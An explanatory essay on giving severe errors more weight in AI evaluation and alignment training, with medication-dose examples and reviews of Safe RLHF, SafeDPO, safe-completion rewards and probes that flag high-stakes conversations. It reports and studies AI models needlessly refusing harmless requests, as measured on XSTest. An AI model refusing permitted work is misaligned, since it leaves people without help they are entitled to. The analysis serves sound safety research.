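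The required penalty is far larger when a developer compares whole models. Suppose one model always writes answers like B, while another writes answers like A but gets the dose right 99% of the time. The second model earns all 22 points when the dose is right and 15 minus the penalty when it is wrong. The first model would have the higher average only if the penalty exceeded 1,093 points. A 10-point penalty lowers the second model's average by less than half a percentage point.

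It is debatable whether the first model should win, because it never mentions warning signs, and a parent who doesn't recognise them may call a doctor too late. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) found that AI systems' responses could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. According to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), more than 80% of those severe errors were omissions. Giving no advice at all could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. A scheme that penalises only dangerous statements would therefore miss most severe errors and reward models for saying less.

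Some newer schemes avoid choosing a penalty. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) lists failures that force the lowest score of 1 out of 5, however good the rest of the conversation is. This settles the ranking of A and B, but a rare 1 still barely changes an average over many conversations. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) records critical failures separately from the weighted score. A developer can then see that a model gave a dangerous dose in 1% of answers, whatever its average. Training is harder, because the training objective has to include a severity score.

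### Severity levels for harmful answers

Levels such as "minor" and "severe" avoid the need for exact points, but people still have to agree on where one level ends and the next begins. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SAFERLHF*, published 265,000 pairs of questions and answers with labels for 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity:

| Level | Harm | Response it requires |
|---|---|---|
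| Minor | Slight discomfort or limited social impact, nothing illegal | Simple personal measures |
| Moderate | Noticeable damage to individuals, even death | A government or professional agency |
| Severe | Harm to groups, such as large-scale casualties | National or international resources |

A tenfold dose that kills one child would be moderate on this scale. The scale makes sense for deciding which authorities should respond, but it mixes severity with the number of people affected. An answer that thousands of parents read could cause many deaths in separate households without any single case being rated severe.

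The levels are also hard to apply. The annotator instructions include an example answer that tells a schoolboy to beat a classmate with an iron rod, and label the harm minor because the injuries probably wouldn't be life-threatening. But the beating would be assault, and the definition of minor harm excludes anything illegal.

Ji and colleagues report that people labelling on their own were inconsistent even after extensive training. They therefore showed annotators GPT-4's suggested label and reasoning first. Agreement between GPT-4, the annotators and various supervisors ranged from 82.3% to 88.2%. These figures don't measure how consistently people judge severity, because they aren't specific to severity labels and the annotators had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

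A classifier trained on the labels identified the severity level with 85% accuracy. It recognised 85% of the moderate cases but only 64% of the severe ones and 47% of the minor ones. Moderate cases made up 72.5% of harmful answers, so a classifier can look accurate while misclassifying more than a third of the severe cases.

In other datasets, agreement on severity labels appears to vary widely. In *MME-Safety* (2026), GPT-4o matched the majority view of human annotators on severity 93.9% of the time. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people who graded the harmfulness of prompts on a four-point scale agreed so poorly that the researchers merged the four levels into two. Agreement was still only moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The choice of examples probably explains much of the difference. The *MME-Safety* annotators saw random samples, whereas *Paved with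 True Intents* chose prompts that a safety classifier had got wrong.

Sometimes labels differ because annotators consistently followed different rules. *CourtGuard* (2026) relabelled answers from *PKU-SAFERLHF* under a stricter policy, and many of the labels that changed were for answers that stated useful facts neutrally. Annotators following the original rules had accepted these answers, but under the new policy they counted as help with something harmful.

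### Who decides how severe an error is

Groups of raters also use the same severity scale differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, studied people who had scored AI-generated images from 0, not harmful, to 4, completely harmful. For each group, they measured whether

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{group's score} = s)$$

rises with $s$. If it does, an image that the group scores 3 is more likely to be unsafe than one it scores 1. They judged "unsafe" in two ways, first by the verdicts of trained experts and then by the scores of everyone outside the group.

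This pattern was weakest for Latinx and East Asian raters when scores were compared with the experts' verdicts. For East Asian raters, the probability didn't rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. Both groups could still separate safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other raters. When scores were compared with those of the rest of the crowd, the pattern was weakest for Black raters, who also separated the images least well.

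Which raters look insensitive to severity depends on who defines severity. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the experts' guidelines may cover harms to marginalised groups that the crowd as a whole overlooks. They warn against using their measure to exclude anyone. In a second dataset, of 107,620 online comments, the pattern was weaker among people for whom religion was important. Raters aged 18 to 24 were the most responsive to severity, perhaps because they knew the slang.

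A developer who uses these scores as weights assumes that a 3 always means three times as much harm as a 1. For some groups, a 3 may not even mean more harm than a 1, at least by the experts' standard. The choice of individual raters also matters because the more inconsistent ones tend to see less harm, as Ghafouri and colleagues found.

Relying on physicians doesn't settle how to weight criteria either. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench weights its criteria without a transparent reason, so different criteria may follow different standards. *GAPS* instead generates rubrics automatically from medical guidelines and the evidence behind them, which gives a better basis for saying that 180 milligrams is right. But the strength of the evidence for a fact doesn't determine how severe an error about it would be, and medical guidelines don't specify how much a correct dose should count relative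 to a warm greeting.

A developer could at least publish the weights and check whether changing them changes the ranking of models. If two models swap places when the penalty for a dangerous dose rises from 10 to 100, the developer has to defend the choice of penalty.

### Errors that nobody listed

A rubric penalises only the errors its writers anticipated. If the rubric for the parent's question had no criterion about the dose, A would get all 15 available points and B would get 4. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which a safe answer and a copy of it with a dose a hundred times too large received indistinguishable scores.

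The main experiment began with answers from OpenAI's o3 model to questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks. Another model, which didn't see the rubric, inserted one medical error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, and changed nothing else. The original and the altered answer often got the same score, especially when the people who wrote the rubric couldn't have anticipated the error.

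Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors and medical students, checked 117 of these altered answers, with two reviewers per answer. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on only 69.2% of the answers, so some of the missed errors may not have been important, though most probably were.

Defenders of rubrics can reply that the solution is to write better ones, and an earlier test by Farrow and colleagues showed that specific criteria help. They used detailed rubrics informed by the correct facts. On the hardest pairs, the correct answer beat the false one 79.2% of the time, counting ties as half a win. When they removed the criteria that checked specific facts, this fell to 66.2%, and the share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

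Language models can also look for missing criteria. *Rubricon* (2026) compares a rubric with a list of candidate criteria and adds any that cover something important the rubric lacks. This works only if the right criteria have been proposed. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best automatic method recovered only 53.8% of the criteria that people had written, and it started from general criteria that people had supplied.

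A broader criterion, such as "contains no false medical claims", needs no list of possible errors, but the grader then has to know facts such as the right dose. Farrow and colleagues found that scores from general rubrics depended heavily on how capable the grader was. Checking claims against retrieved sources caught some errors that rubrics missed, but it also flagged some of the original answers.

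MQM handles unexpected errors better in principle, because reviewers mark whatever they find, but they overlook things too. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had reviewers check an earlier set of marks, which could be their own, another person's or a program's. The quality of the marks improved, mostly because the reviewers found errors that had been missed the first time.

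Overall impressions have the same blind spot and are often less reliable. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), scores on narrow criteria written for each case were more reproducible than several of the broad ratings. That is a good reason to keep rubrics, but the errors they miss matter more when a rubric is used as a training reward. Farrow and colleagues cite work showing that this kind of training can make answers more complete but less factually accurate.

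## Giving severe errors more weight in training

The simplest way to use severity labels in training is to multiply the usual loss on each pair of answers by a weight $w$, as Wang and colleagues did with preference strength. Here the weight comes from whoever assessed the harm, so it doesn't depend on how strongly a rater preferred one answer.

Suppose $w$ is 500 for a pair in which one answer gives a dangerous dose and 1 for a pair that differs only in tone. If the model can't fit every pair, the dose pair counts as much as 500 tone pairs.

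The weight has to reflect how much the two answers differ in severity, not how serious the topic is. If two answers to a medical question both give the right dose, the choice between them is about style, and a weight of 500 would train the model heavily on a preference about headings.

### Wrong labels get the weight too

The weight changes how strongly training pushes the model, but the rater's choice still determines which answer it pushes the model towards. If the rater chose the answer with 1,800 milligrams, which is an overdose, training pushes the model 500 times as hard towards that answer.

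Suppose 90% of raters choose the warm answer, which recommends an overdose. The best-fitting margin is 2.2 in favour of that answer, whether the weight $w$ is 1 or 500, because the weight multiplies the right labels as much as the wrong ones. With a larger weight, training only fits other comparisons less well in order to reproduce that margin.

Experts' choices contain such errors too. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' choices between answers with their own scores for harmlessness. In 4.0% of 5,162 pairs, the choice contradicted the scores. If a developer gave each of 1,000 such pairs a weight of 100, the roughly 40 contradictory ones would affect training as much as 4,000 ordinary pairs. In 46.0% of pairs, the chosen answer scored no higher for harmlessness than the rejected one. Many of these were probably ties between two safe answers, which makes the figure less alarming,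 but it shows how often a clinician's choice carries no information about safety.

Large weights also make training depend on very few examples. If ten of 10,000 pairs have a weight of 500 and the rest have a weight of 1, the full set carries about as much information as 90 equally weighted pairs, according to a standard formula from survey statistics, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. Mislabelling one of the ten then has a large effect. *CompassDPO* (2026) describes a related problem in safety training with DPO, where unreliable comparisons distort the update for the whole batch.

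A developer can also let an algorithm choose the weights. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with weights based on signs of uncertainty and disagreement, then adjusts them to improve results on a validation set. This can reduce the influence of bad labels. With 50,000 examples, its 12-billion-parameter reward model scored 90.5% on RewardBench. But the weights will reflect severity only if the validation set gives severe errors more weight, and most validation sets count every pair equally.

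### Safe RLHF and the cap on average harm

Choosing $w$ means deciding how many improvements in style are worth one dangerous error. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) avoided that decision by setting a limit on harm. Their raters checked each answer for 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

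The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, $R$. The harmlessness rankings and the safety marks train a cost model, $C$, with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big)$$

Here $y_1$ is the answer the rater ranked as more harmful, and $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term orders the answers by harm. The other two set the zero point, so that unsafe answers get a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.

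Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so they capped the average cost instead. With the cap written as $d$, training tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts and answers, and $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. Training adjusts the multiplier as it goes. It raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the cap and lowers it, though never below zero, when the average cost is under the cap.

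Suppose training could produce only two models. One has an average reward of 2.0 and an average cost of 0.5, and the other has a reward of 1.4 and a cost of 0.1. The table shows reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, leaving out the cap because it adds the same amount to both:

| $\lambda$ | Reward 2.0, cost 0.5 | Reward 1.4, cost 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.30 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
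| 2 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

The more helpful model has 0.6 more reward than the safer one but also 0.4 more cost, so the choice between them switches at $\lambda = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. The more helpful model's cost exceeds the cap of 0.2, so $\lambda$ rises past 1.5 and the choice switches to the safer model. The safer model's cost is well under the cap, so $\lambda$ then starts to fall.

A real language model can change gradually and settle between the two. If it behaved like the more helpful model a quarter of the time and like the safer one otherwise, its average cost would be exactly 0.2 and its average reward 1.55. The developer chose only the cap on cost, and the attainable models determined the weight of 1.5 given to cost.

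Dai and colleagues applied the method in three rounds to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. According to their raters, the share of harmful answers on test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and helpfulness also improved. Part of the improvement came from the data, because from the second round the researchers added prompts that had tricked the previous model.

They also tried seven fixed values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 100. Values of 5 and above improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and values of 0.5 and below did the reverse. Even 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. But seven values are a coarse grid. If the multiplier settles at 1.5, a fixed value of 1.5 should in principle favour the same model, so the multiplier's main advantage may be that it finds the right value without many trial runs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to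 a fixed penalty.

A more basic weakness is that the cost, like a reward model's margins, grows with agreement among raters rather than with severity. An insult that everyone recognises can therefore get a higher cost than an overdose that few people notice. Rating helpfulness and harmlessness separately did make the ratings more consistent. Raters agreed on helpfulness 69.00% of the time and on harmlessness 66.53%, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall judgement, but they still disagreed on about a third of the safety comparisons.

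### How an average can hide a disaster

Two models can have the same average cost and very different worst cases. In this invented example, each writes 10,000 answers:

| Costs of the answers | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 cost 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 9,999 cost 0 and one costs 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 |

A cap of 0.2 on the average cost allows both. The problem is worse when costs can be negative. If 99 very safe answers have a cost of −2 each and one harmful answer has a cost of 100, the average is −0.98, which is under the cap, so a model can offset a dangerous answer with many bland ones.

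If the costs measured expected harm, this wouldn't be a decisive objection. One disaster worth 1,000 units would be as bad as 10,000 small harms worth 0.1 each, and averaging would correctly count them equally. But learned costs probably understate how bad disasters are, and some harms, such as deaths, can't be undone or offset by small benefits to other people.

Risk-sensitive methods constrain more than the average outcome. They often use conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst few percent of outcomes. In the table, capping this average at 0.2 for the worst 1% of outcomes would allow the model with many small harms and exclude the one with a disaster.

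*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two stricter successors to Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF replaces the cap on average cost with a guarantee that has to hold with high confidence. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs through a statistical condition called dominance. In its simplest form, dominance means that the new model has no more answers above any given cost than a reference model does.

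Rare disasters are as hard to detect under these rules as in an A/B test. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 answers with no disasters, and a cost model that could detect one if it occurred.

### Ruling out unsafe answers

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original aim of having no unsafe answers. In its theory, an unsafe answer has a reward of minus infinity, so the best possible model never writes one. This works as long as every prompt has at least one safe answer, which could be a refusal.

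In practice, the method edits the preference data using a yes-or-no safety label for each answer. If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other one is safe, the method swaps them. If both are unsafe, it drops the pair. Training then uses DPO with an added margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s_c - s_r - (h_r - h_c)\Delta\big)$$

Here $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the DPO scores of the chosen and rejected answers after any swap, $h$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and $\Delta$ is a number the developer sets. The margin applies only when one answer is safe and the other isn't.

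Swapping the preferred and rejected answers solves the main problem with severity weights. If raters preferred the friendly answer with the overdose but a pharmacist marked it unsafe, the model now learns to prefer the answer with the right dose. Swapping also makes the pharmacist's mistakes matter more, because a safe answer wrongly marked unsafe can lose to a refusal that raters had rightly rejected.

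Swapping also worked better than deleting the pairs in which raters had preferred an unsafe answer. On XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, a model trained on the remaining pairs answered only 26.5% of the harmful prompts safely, while a model trained with SafeDPO answered all of them safely. The theoretical guarantee applies to a perfectly trained model, though. On the main test set, the cost model from the Safe RLHF project still classified about 3% of SafeDPO's answers as unsafe.

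Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change which model is best, because the ideal gap between a safe answer and an unsafe one is already infinite. The margin can still affect actual training, and a $\Delta$ of 50 made the model less helpful. *BSO* (2026) criticises the margin as a heuristic that doesn't follow from the objective.

For severe errors, the bigger limitation is that SafeDPO counts every unsafe answer the same, so an answer that gives a lethal dose gets no more weight than a mild insult. When both answers are unsafe, it also discards the information about which one is less bad.

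A model trained with a single safety setting can remain much more prone to some kinds of harm than others. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), three models trained with ordinary DPO gave harmful responses to 8.3% of prompts about physical harm and 32.6% of those about economic harm. Economic harm made up 3.4% of the training prompts but 7.6% of the test prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

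*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate margin for each category of harm. The margin grows while the model still gives unsafe answers in that category and shrinks once it improves. Yang and colleagues report that across two base models this raised both helpfulness and harmlessness on average, and narrowed the gap between the best and worst categories.

However, these margins depend on how difficult each category is, not on how severe its harms are. With the failure rates above, Cat-DPO would concentrate on economic harm. If the average physical harm were ten times as bad as the average economic one, the 8.3% failure rate for physical harm would do about two and a half times as much damage as the 32.6% rate for economic harm. Equal failure rates across categories are a reasonable goal only if the categories are about equally severe.

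### Rewards that depend on severity

A reward model can grade violations by severity instead of sorting answers into safe and unsafe. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, train one that takes a written safety policy as input along with the answer. To teach it degrees of severity, they have a language model list types of violation within a category, such as kinds of violent content, and rank them by severity. The language model then writes some guidelines that forbid only the worst types and others that also forbid some milder ones. They use a statistical test to remove pairs of guidelines where the supposedly stricter one doesn't reliably catch what the lenient one catches.

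Training scores the same answer under both guidelines. If $S$ is the log-odds that the answer is safe, the intended loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(S_{\text{lenient}} - S_{\text{strict}} - m\big)$$

so the answer should look safer under the lenient guideline by at least about $m$. Jiang and colleagues print the two terms in the opposite order, which is presumably a slip.

Adding these pairs raised accuracy from 58.3% to 76.2% on test pairs made the same way, and from 66.1% to 76.6% on separate pairs from the Safe RLHF data. The second gain is better evidence that the model learned something general. The researchers inspected 100 guideline pairs by hand and agreed with the intended order for 85. The method needs no new human labels, but it relies on a language model to judge what counts as severe.

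Jiang and colleagues then trained a chat model with a reward equal to its safety score times a helpfulness score. In all five settings they report for one of their training methods, their reward model produced the best combined result, but the chat model was less safe than one trained with an ordinary Llama model as the safety grader. In the language-learning setting, for example, safety was lower (0.825 versus 0.931) and helpfulness was higher (4.7 versus 3.0). This could be a good trade if the extra violations were trivial, but the results don't show how severe they were.

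OpenAI used a similar product when training GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain. Earlier models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it. The newer method, safe-completion training, scores the answer itself:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Helpfulness, $h$, can come from doing what the user asked or from offering useful alternatives. The safety score, $s$, is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the safety policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline violation of low severity. For example, with invented scores, a borderline answer with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.5$ earns $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, less than a compliant overview with $h = 0.5$. A flat refusal with $h = 0.1$ earns less than either.

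Severity therefore affects the reward only among milder violations. Once the safety score reaches zero, serious and catastrophic violations receive the same reward. The reward also never falls below zero, so the worst possible answer is rewarded no less than a useless one.

This matters when a model can't predict with certainty whether an answer will break the policy. Suppose a detailed answer has $h = 1$ and a probability $p$ of being a severe violation, and a cautious one has $h = 0.5$ and is certain to be safe. If a severe violation gets a reward of 0, the detailed answer has an expected reward of $1 - p$, which is higher than the cautious answer's 0.5 whenever $p$ is below 50%. If a severe violation got −9 instead, the detailed answer would have the higher expected reward only when $p$ was below 5%.

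Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. In tests with 2,000 prompts, human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's more helpful in 30%. They also called a third fewer of the safe-completion model's answers clearly unsafe. On malicious prompts about illegal activity, an automated grader found the safe-completion model slightly less safe, but Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mild.

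They also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, an older model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. On prompts about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the reward. The comparison is still valuable because it measures how bad the failures were, which a count of unsafe answers would not show.

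### How sure a model should be before it answers

Safety policies like these mostly cover misuse. A wrong dose given in good faith is a factual error, and a model can often avoid it by admitting that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", which discourages such admissions because guessing can only raise the score.

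Their remedy is to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is right. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

"I don't know" scores zero, so answering is better when its expected score is positive. Multiplying that condition by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds $t$. A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

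The rule can also be used in reverse to set a confidence threshold $t$ from an error's severity. If a wrong answer is $L$ times as bad as a right answer is good, then $t = L/(1+L)$. When $L = 500$, the model should be at least 99.8% sure before it answers.

The 2026 version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions, with the scoring rule stated in each prompt. The models declined to answer more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. Adding a consistency check improved scores at every penalty. The model answered each question twice and, when wrong answers carried a penalty, gave an answer only if the two agreed. The same check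 lowered the models' scores on the usual accuracy measure.

These experiments used the score only in tests, but a developer could also use it as a reward in training. The rule doesn't determine how severe an error is. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all errors as equally large, and they consider penalties based on real-world harm impractical because harm depends on the user and the application. They instead propose stating the penalty in the question. A parent asking about fever medicine won't do that, so the model would have to estimate the severity.

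The rule also assumes that saying nothing is harmless. If going without an answer costs the parent $a$, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{L-a}{L+1}$$

With $L = 500$ and $a = 100$, the threshold drops from 99.8% to about 80%. A model can lower $a$ by telling the parent to check the leaflet or ring a pharmacist, which is better than a bare "I don't know" and much better than a guess.

### Needless refusals

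Putting too much weight on safety makes models refuse harmless requests. XSTest measures this with 250 harmless prompts, such as a question about killing someone in a video game, and 200 harmful ones. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge the answers:

| Training method | Harmless prompts refused, fully or partly | Harmful prompts answered safely |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
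| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Compared with Safe RLHF, SafeDPO refused 23 more harmless prompts and gave 31 fewer unsafe answers. That looks worthwhile on a test with almost as many harmful prompts as harmless ones. But if a service received 1,000 harmless prompts like these for every harmful one, SafeDPO would refuse about 590 more harmless prompts for each unsafe answer it avoided. That might still be worthwhile to prevent instructions that could kill someone, but not to prevent a crude joke, and SafeDPO's yes-or-no labels don't record the difference.

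The 590 would be lower in ordinary use, because the test's harmless prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones. A developer would need to know how common each kind of prompt is before using these percentages to choose a method.

In a separate test with human raters, Safe RLHF scored 0.93 for safety and SafeDPO scored 0.94, and both scored 0.50 for helpfulness. Their shared starting model scored 0.43 for safety and 0.87 for helpfulness. Much of the drop in helpfulness came from declining harmful requests, so it overstates how much less helpful the models became for people with legitimate questions.

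Developers can limit needless refusals by scoring answers to harmless prompts differently. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) rates each answer for safety, usefulness and honesty. It puts safety first for harmful prompts, but for harmless ones it uses the lowest of the three scores, so that a high safety score can't make up for a useless answer. An answer that scores 1 for safety and honesty but 0.1 for usefulness would get 0.1, although its average is 0.7. The method depends on sorting prompts correctly, and a question about a child's overdose could easily end up in the wrong group.

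A refusal can also be a severe error. *First, do NOHARM* found that giving no medical advice can cause severe harm. If a developer assigns severity labels based only on what answers contain, harmful refusals will not be labeled as severe, and giving the labels more weight will make the model refuse more often.

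## Directing checking effort to high-stakes answers

Severity weights, cost caps and penalties work only on errors that someone has found. Unaided raters miss many errors, and experts cost far more, so a developer has to decide which answers the experts should check.

The expected value of checking an answer is

$$V = p \times d \times c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the answer contains an error everyone has missed so far, $d$ is the chance that the check finds it, and $c$ is the loss that finding it prevents. Because expert time is limited, it is best to start with the answers that have the highest $V$ per hour of checking.

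*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes a similar ranking of answers, based on how likely each is to be wrong, whether a reviewer could fix it, its impact and the cost of reviewing it. In a benchmark test where reviewers could check 20% of answers, this ranking left less harm than ranking by risk of error alone, though both caught wrong answers about equally well. The reduction in harm depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

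### Sixty hours of expert time

Suppose a developer has 60 expert hours and 300 answers of each of three kinds. As before, one unit of cost is the annoyance of reading one brusque reply, and a wrong dose costs 500 units per reader. The other numbers are also invented:

| Kind of answer | Missed error ($p$) | Check finds it ($d$) | Cost avoided ($c$) | Value of a check | Minutes per check | Value per hour |
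|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual writing | 20% | 90% | 1 | 0.18 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Code | 20% | 50% | 100 | 10 | 50 | 12 |
| Medication | 5% | 80% | 500 | 20 | 10 | 120 |

If the experts spend 20 hours on each kind of answer, they check 240 pieces of writing, 24 pieces of code and 120 medication answers, and avoid about 2,680 units of harm. If they go by value per hour instead, they check all 300 medication answers in 50 hours and spend the other ten on code. That avoids 6,120 units, 2.3 times as much.

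The second plan finds only about 13 errors, while the even split finds about 50. A manager who judged the experts by the number of errors they found would choose the worse plan.

The ranking doesn't depend on exact numbers. The chance of a missed error in a medication answer would have to fall from 5% to 0.5% before code was equally worth checking. Faster checks can also change the ranking. If a tool cut code review from 50 minutes to five without missing more bugs, an hour spent checking code would be worth as much as an hour spent checking medication answers.

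I would still keep a few hours for random checks. A developer who never checks casual writing won't find out if the 20% figure is wrong or if some "casual" prompts are about medicine. Checks on training data can also be worth more than the table implies, because a corrected label affects the model's answers to many later prompts.

The formula also doesn't specify whose losses to count. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that companies will pay for expert checks when failures are expensive for them, as in medicine or finance, but will spend very little when harm is spread thinly across many people and liability is weak. A small error that reaches millions of people could therefore easily go unchecked.

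### Identifying high-stakes prompts

The simplest method is a topic rule, such as sending a pharmacist every answer that mentions a medicine and a number. Anyone can understand and audit the rule. But it flags a short story that mentions a dose, and it misses the answer to a parent who asks how many spoonfuls of "the pink stuff" a toddler can have.

An AI classifier handles unusual wording better. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) includes instructions for a model to flag conversations that could significantly affect someone's health, safety or legal status, involve substantial financial loss or security risks, or influence irreversible outcomes. The drawback is the expense of running another language model on every conversation.

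McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found a much cheaper way. As a language model reads a conversation, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. In essence, the researchers' preferred probe computes

$$P(\text{high stakes}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t w_t\,(v \cdot a_t)\Big)$$

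where $a_t$ holds the activations for token $t$, $v$ is a learned direction that scores how high-stakes the token looks, and $w_t$ is a learned weight for how much that token matters. The chat model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs about a million times less computation than a separate language model.

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. On average, a probe had a more than 91% chance of scoring a random high-stakes conversation above a random low-stakes one, about as well as a medium-sized language model did.

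The probe is less useful on its own than that figure suggests. With the threshold set so that 1% of low-stakes conversations were falsely flagged, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. If 1,000 of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 430 of them, miss 570, and falsely flag 990 low-stakes ones.

A lower threshold catches more high-stakes conversations, but a false-alarm rate of 20% would also flag 19,800 low-stakes ones. That is too many for experts to review, but a second classifier could handle them. McKenzie and colleagues therefore sent the cases with the least certain probe scores to a language model and averaged the two scores. This combination typically performed as well as the language model alone while using a half to a third of the compute.

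The probe wrongly flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors, apparently because of the word "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" also sometimes caused errors. Jokes could lower the score of a dangerous request, and so could placing the request after a harmless one about a trip to Barcelona.

GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers dropped conversations it labelled ambiguous. People mostly agreed with its labels on samples, but real traffic includes ambiguous conversations, so the probe would probably miss more in use than it did in testing.

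Knowing that a topic is serious helps a reviewer estimate $c$, but not the chance that the answer is wrong. Estimating that chance requires some sign of how reliable the answer is. *The Checking Problem* (2026) found that when a tool gives no such sign, people have to review all of its output to stay within a set error rate. Requiring citations and stated confidence cut the share they had to review to 49%, and the error rate stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool verify its own work cut the share to 44%, but the error rate exceeded the limit.

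*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI filter that rejects as many invalid scientific solutions as possible before experts see them, while capping the share of valid ones it rejects. A filter for medical answers could instead clear as many safe answers as possible, with a strict cap on the share of dangerous ones it lets through.

### AI critics of code

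In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether an AI critic could help people find errors in ChatGPT's code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe them. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code. Since they knew about the bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it, which is hard to judge with ordinary answers. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

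CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each example. But it also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints. When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions were more thorough than human reviews and contained fewer invented bugs than the unedited critiques.

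The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, they asked a person to look again, and in 24% of cases that person lowered the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged and reviewers could have accepted some false complaints. Still, the results suggest checking the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first, since this made reviewers more likely to find a problem.

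OpenAI has since put AI code review into regular use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of several ways to monitor what coding models produce. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz (2025) reported that the system reviews every code change proposed inside the company and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. The system did much better with access to the whole codebase than with only the change.

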